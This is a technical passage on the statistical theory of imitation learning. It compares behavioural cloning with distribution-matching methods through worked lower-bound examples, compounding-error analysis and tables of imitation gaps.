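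The other two events are also unnecessary. The slope argument holds for any number of demonstrations that start in state 2. A state missing from the data at a later step doesn't matter, because no action there affects the reward or the next state.

Smaller leans also cause some loss. For $H\ge4$, the fit at the later steps outweighs the fit at step 1, so whenever $\delta$ is positive, the learner takes a2 in state 2 just often enough to match the recorded frequency, or every time if even that is too little. An episode therefore starts in state 2 and continues with a2 with probability $\min(2\delta,q)$. Half of these episodes would have reached the rewarding state under a1, so the learner's probability of being there falls by half that amount at each of the $H-1$ rewarded steps. Hence

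$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi^M)=\begin{cases}(H-1)\,\min(\delta,\;q/2) & \text{if }\delta>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For 100 demonstrations, a horizon of 10 and $q=0.1$, exact binomial probabilities give the following distribution:

| Demonstrations in state 2 from step 2 | Share of datasets | Learner's probability of a2 in state 2 at step 1 | Imitation gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 or fewer | 54.0% | 0 | 0 |
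| 51 | 7.8% | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 52 | 7.4% | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 53 | 6.7% | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 54 | 5.8% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 55 or more | 18.4% | 1 | 0.45 |

The learner departs from the expert in 46% of datasets, and in 18% of all datasets it never takes the expert's action in state 2 at step 1. The 18% figure approaches 16% as $N$ grows, and is higher here because the threshold coincides with a possible count, 55. The average gap is 0.142, about 3% of the expert's return. The datasets in the last row contribute 0.083 of this, and the mixed policies the other 0.059.

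For large $N$, the normal approximation gives an average gap of about $0.16\,(H-1)/\sqrt N$, to which the two kinds of dataset contribute nearly equally. Cutting the average gap to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

The formula also implies that when $\delta$ lies between 0 and $q/2$, the learner's expected return equals the average return of the demonstrations. Each demonstration earns $H-1$ if its coin toss leads to state 1 and nothing otherwise, so this average is $(H-1)(\tfrac12-\delta)$. In that range, if the expert was unlucky in the recorded episodes, the learner adopts a policy that does equally badly on average. It can't match good luck in the same way, because no action leads to state 1 more than half the time. In the 60–40 dataset, the demonstrations average 3.6, but the learner still earns 4.05 because too few of its episodes start in state 2 for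 its return to fall that low.

The standard error of the average return in the demonstrations is $(H-1)/(2\sqrt N)$, which equals the gap in the lower-bound proof. The return in this task has the largest variance its range allows. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* states its lower bounds in terms of the variance of the accumulated reward, so they differ from task to task.

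### How much the rarity of state 2 matters

Swamy and colleagues make state 2 rare by setting $q=1/\sqrt N$, but the formula for the gap holds for any $q$. The next table varies only how often an episode starts in state 2, still with $N=100$ and $H=10$. The averages again come from exact binomial probabilities.

| Probability $q$ of starting in state 2 | Share of datasets in which the learner always takes a2 there | Average probability of a2 there | Average imitation gap |
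| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 46% | 0.46 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.32 | 0.142 |
| 0.2 | 3% | 0.19 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | below 1 in a million | 0.08 | 0.179 |

Suppose 55 of the 100 demonstrations are in state 2 at step 2. If $q=0.1$, the learner takes a2 every time it starts in state 2. If $q=0.5$, it takes a2 only a fifth of the time it starts there, but it starts there five times as often. Both policies put the learner in state 2 exactly 55% of the time and have a gap of 0.45.

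When $q$ stays constant and $N$ grows, the limit $q/2$ eventually stops mattering, and the average gap approaches

$$\frac{H-1}{2\sqrt{2\pi N}}\approx\frac{0.20\,(H-1)}{\sqrt N}.$$

This is slightly more than with $q=1/\sqrt N$. The $1/\sqrt N$ rate therefore does not depend on a rare state, though rarity makes the mistake easier to notice. A single task with $q=\tfrac12$ shows this rate for every large $N$, whereas the original proof changes the starting distribution with $N$.

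Most of the sampling error that misleads the learner is in the frequencies of the common states, not the rare one. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) attributes to Berend and Kontorovich a bound on each outcome's contribution to the expected TV error. An outcome with probability $p$ contributes at most $p$ if $p$ is below $1/N$, and about $\tfrac12\sqrt{p/N}$ otherwise. With $N = 100$ demonstrations, the bound is 0.016 for a state of probability 0.1 and 0.035 for one of probability 0.5. The rare starting state is the only place where the learner can act to offset the error in the common states.

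When a state is much rarer than $1/\sqrt N$, almost any positive $\delta$ exceeds $q/2$, so the learner takes a2 there in nearly half of all datasets. Each mistake loses only $(H-1)q/2$, so the average loss is close to $(H-1)q/4$, which does not depend on the number of demonstrations.

More data therefore reduces the average gap very slowly at first. With $q=0.01$ and $H=10$, the gap is 0.021 for 100 demonstrations and 0.014 for 10,000. About a hundred of those 10,000 demonstrations show the expert taking a1 in state 2 at step 1, yet in about 16% of such datasets the learner never takes a1 there. The gap begins to fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ only beyond $N=1/q^2$, which is 10,000 here. With a million demonstrations it is about 0.002.

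### How close the two bounds are

For two states and large $N$, the upper bound with Han and colleagues' constant allows an average loss of $0.80/\sqrt N$ per step, four times the average loss of $0.20/\sqrt N$ per rewarded step in the task with constant $q$. One factor of two arises because half of the datasets lean towards state 1 and cause no loss. The other comes from the triangle inequality, which allows for a learner that overshoots the recorded frequencies by as much as they differ from the expert's. The learner in this task stops when it reaches the recorded frequencies.

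Xu and colleagues use their tasks in which every state is absorbing to show that the factor $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ is also necessary, which can't be shown with a two-state task. If the learner breaks ties in the worst way, its average gap equals half the expected sum of absolute differences between the recorded and true frequencies. This gap can be of order $H\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$.

A variation on the two-state task gives the same factor without relying on ties. Suppose a task consists of $|\mathcal S|/2$ separate copies of the two-state task, each with $q=\tfrac12$, and the environment picks one copy at random for each episode. Each copy then has about $2N/|\mathcal S|$ demonstrations, so the average loss within a copy is of order $H\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$ once $2N/|\mathcal S|$ is reasonably large. The actual number of demonstrations per copy fluctuates, which changes the constant but not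 the order.

### What the lower bound applies to

The two-state task is a worst-case counterexample, so nobody can prove that empirical moment matching with TV distance always has an average gap that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$ or grows more slowly than $H$. It does not determine the gap on other tasks. The counterexample requires actions with lasting effects and a reward in the state that the wrong action makes less likely, and the argument works only for a horizon of at least 4. Xu and colleagues prove that on a class of tasks modelled on robot locomotion, the same learner's average gap stays below a constant however long the horizon is.

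The result also does not limit every learner that has the same information. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, prove that Mimic-MD, which uses the known transitions to estimate the expert's frequencies, has an average gap of order $H\log H/N$ on every two-state task. The slower $1/\sqrt N$ rate therefore comes from using the raw recorded frequencies as the target. A limit on all learners needs a different kind of proof, one showing that every learner has some task that is hard for it.

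The choice of distance matters even among methods that match the raw frequencies. GAIL uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and although Ho and Ermon do not analyse this task, its effect here is easy to calculate. For small differences between two frequencies that are both well above zero, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. Its penalty for an action that never appears in the data grows in proportion to how often the learner takes that action. Small shifts in action frequencies in the common states therefore add little to the divergence compared with taking an action absent from the data.

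Suppose the learner exactly minimises this divergence, summed over the steps, and about the expected number of demonstrations start in state 2. It then departs from the expert only when $(H-1)\delta$ exceeds about $\ln 2\approx0.69$. For $H=10$ and ten starts in state 2, this requires at least 58 of 100 demonstrations to be in state 2 from step 2 onwards, compared with 51 under TV distance. If $H$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, such a large imbalance becomes very unlikely. In the 60–40 dataset, the learner still makes the mistake, but it takes a2 on only about a fifth of its visits to state 2 at step 1, and the gap is 0.09 instead of 0.45.

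## States missing from the demonstrations: behavioural cloning and compounding errors

When the expert is deterministic, cloning makes errors only in states missing from the demonstrations, and such states almost never arose in the two-state task. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a task in which missing states are common and one wrong guess loses the rest of the episode's reward. They used it to prove that cloning can have an average imitation gap of order $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$, and that no learner without knowledge of the transitions has a better worst case.

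### A task with a bad state that no action leaves

One of the $|\mathcal S|$ states, $b$, is a bad state that gives no reward and keeps the agent there until the episode ends. In every other state, the expert takes one particular action at each step. That action gives a reward of 1, and the environment then draws the next state from the starting distribution $\rho$. Any other action gives no reward and leads to $b$.

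The starting distribution is

$$\rho=\big(\underbrace{\zeta,\dots,\zeta}_{|\mathcal S|-2},\;1-(|\mathcal S|-2)\zeta,\;0\big),\qquad \zeta=\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

There are $|\mathcal S|-2$ rare states, one common state, and the state $b$, where no episode starts. The expert never enters $b$ and earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of $H$.

The value of $\zeta$ maximizes the harm from missing states. A state of probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected missing mass, a contribution that is largest at $p=1/(N+1)$. A more common state would probably appear in the data, and the learner would seldom meet a rarer one.

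### How the squared horizon arises

A given rare state is absent from all $N$ demonstrations at a given step with probability $(1-\zeta)^N$, which is slightly more than $1/e$. The expected missing mass at each step is therefore

$$m\approx\frac{|\mathcal S|-2}{N+1}\Big(1-\frac1{N+1}\Big)^N\ge\frac{|\mathcal S|-2}{e(N+1)}.$$

In a missing state the learner has to guess. Rajaraman and colleagues choose the expert's action uniformly at random for every state and step, so the recorded actions give no information about the unrecorded ones. Any guess is then wrong with probability $1-1/|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The chance of a wrong action at each step outside $b$ is therefore $w=m(1-1/|\mathcal A|)$.

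A wrong action at step $t$ loses the reward at that step and at all later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. The expected gap is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\,w(1-w)^{t-1}\;\approx\;w\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2},$$

where the approximation holds as long as $wH$ is small. Since $w$ is of order $|\mathcal S|/N$, the gap is of order $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of rewards it then loses.

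Cloning never does worse than this rate on any task with a deterministic expert. Until its first mistake, the learner visits states with the same probabilities as the expert. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most the missing mass at that step, which averages no more than $|\mathcal S|/(eN)$. The mistake costs at most $H-t+1$, so the average gap is at most

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,H(H+1)}{2eN}.$$

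The bound for TV matching was $H\sqrt{(|\mathcal S|-1)/N}$, which grows more slowly with the horizon than the cloning bound but shrinks more slowly with the number of demonstrations. For 12 states and 50 steps, the two bounds are equal at about 1,150 demonstrations. With 10,000 demonstrations, the cloning bound is 0.56 and the matching bound is 1.66. With 100, the matching bound is 16.6, while the cloning bound is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum return of 50.

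### Ten rare states and 1,000 demonstrations

Suppose there are ten rare states, so that $|\mathcal S|=12$, and two actions, with $N=1{,}000$ and $H=50$. Each rare state has probability 1/1,001 at every step and is missing from the data at that step with probability 0.368, so about 184 of the 500 combinations of rare state and step have no recorded action. The expected missing mass is 0.0037 per step, and half of the guesses are wrong, so $w\approx0.0018$.

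If the cloned policy acts at random wherever it has no data, it guesses wrong in 8.8% of episodes and loses about 26 units of reward each time, so its average gap is 2.28 out of 50. The original proof gives a lower bound of 1.10 for these numbers. This is smaller because the proof includes only missing states that the learner reaches in the first half of the episode and assigns each wrong guess a loss of only half the horizon.

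Only the horizon varies in the next table. The last column shows what the gap would be if a wrong action lost only that step's reward and the environment then drew the next state as usual.

| Horizon $H$ | Average imitation gap | Share of the expert's return | Gap without compounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.59 | 2.4% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 2.28 | 4.6% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 8.75 | 8.7% | 0.18 |
| 500 | 173 | 35% | 0.92 |
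| 1,000 | 543 | 54% | 1.84 |

Doubling a short horizon nearly quadruples the gap. At long horizons the gap grows more slowly, because the learner has often already reached $b$ and cannot do any worse.

The gap also varies little between datasets. With 50 steps, its standard deviation is about 0.16, because the gap is the sum of many small contributions from missing states. The matching learner's loss in the two-state task varied much more between datasets.

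The two failures also respond differently to extra data. If the probability of the rare states stays at 1/1,001, cloning has an average gap of 5.4 with 100 demonstrations, 2.3 with 1,000 and 0.0003 with 10,000. Once the rare states have appeared at every step, more demonstrations add no information about a deterministic expert's actions. Cloning's $1/N$ rate holds only because the proof makes the states rarer as the dataset grows. Matching, by contrast, can keep its slower $1/\sqrt N$ rate on a single fixed task.

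### Why querying the expert does not help in this task

The lower bound covers every learner that doesn't know the transitions. Each learner's gap is at least of this order when averaged over all possible choices of the expert's actions, so each learner must have a gap that large for at least one expert.

The bound also covers the active setting, in which the learner queries the expert during its own $N$ episodes. If the learner ignores the expert's advice in a good state, it falls into $b$ and learns nothing more about the good states in that episode. It therefore learns most by following the expert's advice at every step, and $N$ such episodes give the same information as $N$ demonstrations.

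Knowing the transitions would change the result, because the learner could see that one action leads to a state that appears in no demonstration. Rajaraman and colleagues also caution, in the published version of their paper, that these are worst-case bounds. The bounds do not show that cloning outperforms other methods on the more structured tasks that occur in practice.

### The earlier analysis by Ross and Bagnell

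The $H^2$ factor already appeared in a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell. They considered a learner that disagrees with a deterministic expert with average probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured in the states the expert visits. They proved that the learner's gap is at most $\min\{H,\epsilon H^2\}$ and gave an example in which a learner with that error rate loses on the order of $\epsilon H^2$. Training measures the error in the expert's states, but the learner's mistakes can take it to other states. Researchers call this problem covariate shift.

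Their example assumes the error rate without showing that a learner with $N$ demonstrations has to make errors that often. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning has a gap of exactly zero on this example after a single demonstration. In the task with the bad state, however, the missing mass forces an error rate of order $|\mathcal S|/N$ on every learner.

To reduce compounding error, researchers developed methods that query the expert during training. The best known is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011. The learner acts with its current policy, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on those examples.

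How much this helps depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure recoverability with a parameter $\mu$, the most that a single wrong action can reduce the expected total reward if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's guarantee is of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/N$, where $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner chooses from. In the task above, even the expert can't leave $b$, so $\mu=H$ and the guarantee again contains $H^2$.

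A small change to the task makes queries useful. Suppose there are 100 actions and one of them, known to the expert, leads from $b$ back to a newly drawn good state. After a wrong action, the expert now loses only two steps of reward, so $\mu=2$. The demonstrations still never include $b$, and a cloned policy that acts at random there has a 1% chance of leaving at each step. With the other numbers unchanged, its average gap is about 3.8.

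A learner that can query the expert could stay in $b$ for one of its training episodes, querying the right action at each step without taking it. It would still choose wrong actions in the rare states, but it would have learned which action leaves $b$ at each step, and its gap would fall to about 0.36.

### Policies that use the same parameters at every step

The bounds so far assume that each step is learned separately, with its own table of actions. Engineers usually train one network for the whole episode, so a recorded action at step 3 also affects the policy at step 7. Foster and colleagues show that sharing a network across steps can remove one factor of $H$ from the bound.

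They study cloning with log loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each recorded action. Their guarantee for a deterministic expert has three conditions. The total reward of an episode must lie between 0 and a known limit $R$, the set $\Pi$ must contain the expert's policy, and $\Pi$ must be finite (they extend the result to infinite sets of limited complexity). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is then at most

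$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

When every policy in $\Pi$ is deterministic, a short argument gives a bound of the same form. Let $D$ be the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert at least once in an expert episode. Its gap is at most $RD$, because it earns the same reward as the expert in all the other episodes. The chance that $N$ demonstrations show no disagreement is $(1-D)^N\le e^{-ND}$. Adding this chance over all the policies in $\Pi$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that agrees with all the data has

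$$D\le\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The older analysis bounds the average error per step, then multiplies by $H$ to allow for mistakes spread over different episodes. This bound is loose when the mistakes cluster in a few episodes. Measuring error over whole episodes avoids the extra factor of $H$.

If the policy set $\Pi$ contains only deterministic policies, including the expert, minimizing log loss and minimizing the number of errors both select the policies that agree with every recorded action. The improvement then comes entirely from the analysis. The choice of loss can matter when $\Pi$ also contains policies that choose actions at random.

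The horizon now enters through $R$ and through the size of $\Pi$. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R=H$. If policies use the same state-to-action table at every step, there are $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$ of them, so $\log|\Pi|=|\mathcal S|\log|\mathcal A|$ and the gap grows linearly with $H$. If they use a separate table for each step, $\log|\Pi|=H|\mathcal S|\log|\mathcal A|$ and the gap is again quadratic in $H$. This is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which needs an expert whose actions at different steps are unrelated.

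For 12 states, two actions, 50 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, the short argument with $\delta=0.1$ gives a bound of 0.53 for a single table and 20.9 for separate tables. The actual improvement can be even larger. Suppose the expert in the worked example always took the same action in a given state, and the learner used a single table. The 1,000 demonstrations would contain about 50 visits to each rare state across all steps, and the chance of missing one would be about $e^{-50}$. Missing states would become common again only if the rare states had a probability near $1/(NH)$. The average gap would then be about 0.05, compared with 2.28 for separate tables.

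Linear growth in $H$ is the best possible in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every learner loses at least a constant times $H/N$, even if it can query the expert, knows the transitions, and makes mistakes that reduce the reward by only one unit. Querying the expert therefore doesn't improve the guarantee for every set of policies, but it can help when the steps have separate tables and mistakes are recoverable, as in the variation with an exit from $b$.

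They also trained cloned policies on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with episodes of different lengths. They rescaled rewards so that longer episodes weren't worth more. As episodes grew longer, the loss stayed the same on the walking task and decreased slightly on the game, which is what the bound predicts for a shared network with $R$ held constant.

### Experts that choose at random

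Sampling fluctuation affects cloning too when the expert is stochastic. Suppose the expert's first step is a random choice, with equal probability, between an action that leads to full reward for the rest of the episode and one that leads to none. If 45 of 100 demonstrations contain the rewarded action, the cloned policy takes it 45% of the time. Its expected return is lower than the expert's by 5% of the reward available after that step.

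Foster and colleagues bound the gap in this setting by a term of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{N}},$$

plus a term that shrinks roughly as $R/N$. Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices change its expected future reward, added up over the steps. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds $R^2$. In the coin-toss example it is close to $H^2/4$, so the gap is of order $H/\sqrt N$. To keep the gap constant as episodes become longer, the number of demonstrations has to grow as $H^2$, even with shared parameters. Their lower bound shows that this is unavoidable in the worst case, with or without queries.

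Rajaraman and colleagues give a bound for stochastic experts of order $|\mathcal S|H^2\log N/N$, which shrinks faster than the rate of Foster and colleagues. Their bound is on the loss averaged over datasets, so a dataset with 55 rewarded actions offsets one with 45. The slower rate describes the loss a learner may incur on the one dataset it has.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert's policy

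All these guarantees for cloning assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates. This assumption can fail if the network is too small to represent that policy, or if the expert used information that the learner can't observe. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study cloning when the assumption fails. Their results also apply to language models trained to predict the next token, since that training is a form of cloning.

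They compare policies by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole episodes,

$$D_{\mathsf H}^2(p,q)=\sum_x\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2,$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that the best available policy is at squared distance $\epsilon^2$ from the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues give examples in which log-loss cloning selects a policy at a squared distance of order $\min(1,\epsilon^2H)$ instead. More demonstrations do not remove this factor of $H$, because it has nothing to do with missing states.

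The result can be much worse if a candidate policy gives some action a probability of zero. For example, a learner might have to choose between two candidates. One copies the expert everywhere except in a state that the expert visits in one episode out of 1,000, where it never takes the expert's action. The other acts at random everywhere. As soon as one demonstration visits that state, the nearly perfect policy has infinite log loss, and cloning selects the random one. This happens in about 10% of datasets with 100 demonstrations and 63% of those with 1,000. Here the failure occurs because the rare state appears in the data, so a larger dataset makes it more likely.

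Rohatgi and colleagues describe a smoothed loss that keeps the squared distance within a factor of roughly $H$ of the best available, provided the learner has access to the probabilities the expert gives to its actions. They also prove that no method that sums a separate loss for each step can, in general, improve on a factor of order $H$, even if it queries the expert.

A method that compares distributions over whole episodes can reduce the error amplification factor to a constant, but it requires solving a difficult min-max problem. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor for a simple class of sequence models. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid compounding errors, but extracting it can take too much computation.

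### When a value function is easier to represent

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find a benefit from queries that does not depend on the horizon. The expert's value function gives the expected future reward of taking an action in a state and following the expert afterwards. It can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, it gives equally good actions the same value, while the policy also has to specify which one the expert prefers.

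The OVI algorithm needs a set of candidate value functions that includes the expert's, but it does not need to represent the expert's policy. It learns one step of the episode at a time. At each step, it runs the policy it has learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. It then repeatedly picks the candidate value function under which the expert's actions look best compared with the learner's, and shifts its policy towards the actions this function values more highly. The number of queries it needs depends on the number of candidate value functions, not candidate policies, but grows with the horizon as $H^5$ or faster.

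Under the same assumption, Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks on which any learner that has only demonstrations needs a number of them proportional to the number of states, even though two candidate value functions suffice. A learner that matches the expert's return in some other way may reach states that the expert never visits, and the demonstrations contain no actions for those states. On these tasks, OVI needs only one query in such a state.

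Knowing the reward helps less. It has been proved that even a learner that knows the exact reward function and can query the expert may need a number of episodes proportional to the number of states, because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them.

OVI is consistent with the earlier lower bound. In the task with the bad state, the value function is positive for the expert's action and zero for the other, so it determines the policy. With 11 good states, 50 steps and two actions, there are $2^{550}$ possible value functions, as many as there are relevant policies.

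Viano and colleagues tested the difference in four small control tasks. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two hidden layers of between 2 and 64 units each. Cloning received 10 demonstrations, while DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds of queries. With 64 units, cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks. With smaller networks, both got worse, and OVI kept a higher average return. The experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps, which the proof does not cover. They also used network size as a stand-in for the ability to represent the expert's policy.

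## Tasks in which matching recovers the right action at unseen states

Behavioral cloning has no information about which action to take in a state missing from the demonstrations. A matching learner that knows the transitions can choose an action there by its effect on which states come later, because the demonstrations show how often the expert visits those states. On some tasks this is enough to recover the expert's action in every state at every step except the last, even from a single demonstration.

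### A row of states with gaps in the data

Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a row of $n$ states. The expert always takes the same action, which moves it to a state drawn uniformly from the row. A small dataset misses some states, where cloning has no action to copy. Matching still takes the expert's action there because that action can lead back to states in the data.

They give the example informally, without numbers. Suppose the row has ten states and the only other action leads to a state $b$ outside the row, where the agent then stays. With five demonstrations, a given row state is missing at a given step with probability $0.9^5\approx0.59$. Suppose the demonstrations visit four of the ten states at some later step, with frequencies 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A learner that copies the expert is in each of the ten states with probability 0.1.

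Now suppose the learner takes the other action in one missing state at an earlier step. The loss at that step stays the same, because the data contain neither action there and either one adds 0.1. At the later step, the learner's probability of being in $b$ rises from 0 to 0.1, and its probability of being in each row state falls from 0.10 to 0.09. This adds 0.10 to the loss at $b$ and 0.04 at the four recorded states, where the learner was already below the recorded frequency, and subtracts 0.06 at the six unrecorded states. The loss rises by 0.08 in total, so the learner does better by taking the expert's action.

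There is a shorter way to do this sum. Two distributions that both add up to one differ by the same total amount in each direction, so

$$\sum_s|\hat d_t(s)-d_t(s)|=2\sum_s\max\{0,\;\hat d_t(s)-d_t(s)\}.$$

The right-hand side is twice the learner's total shortfall, which is how much less often it visits recorded states than they appear in the data. In the example, the shortfall rises from 0.60 to 0.64. A wrong action can improve the fit at a later step only by taking the learner more often to a state with a shortfall.

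### Good states and bad states

Xu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a class of tasks modelled on simulated locomotion, where a robot that makes a wrong move falls over and earns nothing more. Every episode starts in a good state, and the class has four conditions:

- In a good state, the expert's action has reward 1 and every other action has reward 0. In a bad state, every action has reward 0.
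- The expert's action in a good state can lead to any good state, each with positive probability, and never leads to a bad one. (The formal definition omits the last part, but the proof uses it.)
- No other action leads to a good state.
- Bad states lead only to bad states.

The task with the bad state $b$ in the previous section belongs to this class. Cloning has its worst-case gap, of order $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$, on that task.

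For a learner that knows the transitions and exactly minimises the summed TV distance, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^E)-J(\pi^M)\big]\;\le\;\min\Big\{1,\;2\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|-1}{N}}\Big\}.$$

The bound is called horizon-free because the horizon does not appear on its right-hand side. Unlike the general bound for matching, it is informative from the first demonstration.

Their smallest example has two good states, one bad state and two steps. Each episode is equally likely to start in either good state, and the expert's action draws one of them again with equal probability. There are two demonstrations. Both start in state 1, so the data lack state 2 at step 1, and at step 2 they are in different good states. Cloning guesses in state 2 at step 1, so in a quarter of episodes it starts there, picks the wrong action and loses both units of reward. Its gap is 0.5. A matching learner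 that takes the expert's action in that state with probability $\beta$ and copies the expert elsewhere has a loss of $2-\beta$, which is smallest at $\beta=1$, where the gap is zero.

### Working backwards from the last step

The theorem rests on a stronger result, that every minimising policy takes the expert's action in every good state at steps 1 to $H-1$, including states missing from the data. Xu and colleagues call their proof stage-coupled because it uses the effect of each action on the loss at later steps. The general bound ignores this effect and adds up the sampling errors at each step.

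The proof proceeds by backward induction from step $H-1$ to step 1. Suppose the learner follows the expert at all steps between $h$ and the last one, and consider its choice in a good state at step $h$. The expert's action is always among the best choices at that step, because in a missing state every action gives the same loss, and in a recorded state the triangle inequality shows that no action fits better than the recorded one.

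The loss at later steps breaks the tie. If the learner sometimes takes a wrong action at step $h$, it has some probability of being in a bad state at every later step, so its probabilities for the good states sum to less than one. The recorded frequencies of the good states sum to one, so at each later step the learner's probability must fall short of the recorded frequency in at least one recorded state. Switching to the expert's action would raise the learner's probability of being in every good state, including that one. This would reduce the shortfall at every later step without increasing it anywhere, so it would lower the loss.

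This step uses the condition that the expert's action can reach every good state. Without it, switching might add probability only to states the learner already visits too often, and the loss could stay the same. (At the last step, where the learner may still mix actions, the proof applies the same argument to pairs of states and actions.)

This argument holds even when sampling error puts the recorded frequencies of the good states far from the true ones. The learner can't improve its fit by departing from the expert's action, because its only alternative leads to states with a recorded frequency of zero. Xu and colleagues also show that the expert's policy attains the minimum loss on these tasks. By contrast, in the 60–40 dataset from the two-state task, the expert's policy had a loss 0.7 above the minimum.

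### The error left at the last step

No later step can break the ties at step $H$. As in the one-step example with four and six demonstrations, the learner can take the expert's action in an under-represented state with any probability from $\hat d_H(s)/d_H(s)$ to 1. In a missing state, this range starts at zero. The learner may therefore choose wrongly at the last step, but it has already collected the other $H-1$ rewards, so it can lose at most one unit.

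The published constant is larger than necessary. The learner reaches the last step with the expert's state probabilities, and its probability of taking a wrong action there is at most the sum of $d_H(s)-\hat d_H(s)$ over the under-represented states. This sum is the total variation distance between the true and recorded state frequencies. The expected value of this distance is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{(|\mathcal S|-1)/N}$, a quarter of the expression in the theorem.

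In the previous section's worked example, with 12 states, 50 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, cloning had an average gap of 2.28. The theorem limits the gap of matching to 0.21, and that gap would average only about 0.005 even if the learner resolved every tie in the worst way.

### Measurements on a 20-state task

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on a task from their class with 19 equally likely good states, one bad state and two actions. The next table gives the average gaps over 20 runs with a horizon of 1,000. The last column gives the exact average for a perfect minimiser that breaks every tie in the worst way, which is $(18/19)^N$ for these numbers of demonstrations.

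| Demonstrations | Cloning, measured | Matching, measured | Matching, worst ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 998.87 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 998.57 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 998.12 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 997.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

With one demonstration, the cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability 0.47 at each step, so it collects only about 1.1 units of reward before it reaches the bad state. Matching loses less than one unit, and this loss hardly changes with the horizon, rising from 0.69 at 100 steps to 0.71 at 2,000.

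The estimate of the expert's frequencies is nevertheless very inaccurate. At 1,000 steps and one demonstration, the absolute differences between the recorded and true frequencies add up to 1,895 out of a possible 2,000. A bound based on this sum can't explain a gap of 0.71. The experiment confirms the theorem on a task built to satisfy its conditions, but it doesn't show that real locomotion tasks satisfy them.

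The measured learners used gradient-based optimisation, which finds only an approximate minimum. For a policy whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, Xu and colleagues prove a bound of the same order plus a term proportional to $8\varepsilon/c$. The bound holds if, at every step, the policy has some chance of taking the expert's action in at least one good state. Here $c$ is the smallest probability that the policy reaches any particular good state at a later step after taking the expert's action in another. They measured $\varepsilon/c$ as 0.42 to 0.44 for horizons from 100 to 2,000. The extra term is therefore about 3.5, well above the measured gap, but it does not grow with the horizon.

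Rare states make this guarantee much weaker. In the 12-state example, a rare state has probability 1/1,001, so $c$ can't exceed 1/1,001. An optimisation error of only 0.001, in a loss that can be as large as 100, makes the extra term at least 8.

### When the conditions fail

Xu and colleagues use tasks with isolated absorbing states to show matching at its worst. These tasks don't meet two of the conditions, because the expert's action can't reach the other good states and a wrong action keeps the agent in a good state. As a result, every step has the same ties as the last step in the class above.

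One example task has 19 such states, equally likely at the start, with two actions, 1,000 steps and one demonstration. If ties are broken in the worst way, matching loses $18/19$ of a unit at every step, or 947 in total, compared with 0.95 when wrong actions lead to a bad state. Cloning loses 474, because it guesses right half the time and its mistakes don't compound. Xu and colleagues expect this failure to be rare in practice, since few tasks consist of isolated states. The two-state task has the same rate of loss without isolated states or ties, so the failure is broader than their construction suggests.

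In *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions*, later retitled *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond*, Xu, Li and Yu (2021) set out to explain why conventional matching usually did better than cloning in experiments, even though the known worst-case bounds imply that cloning should need fewer demonstrations to guarantee a gap below 1. They ran both methods on a task with a bad absorbing state, where the bound for matching was far too pessimistic, and on a modified task where it was tight. They concluded that the worst-case tasks differ between the two methods, so comparing their worst cases does not show which is better on a given task.

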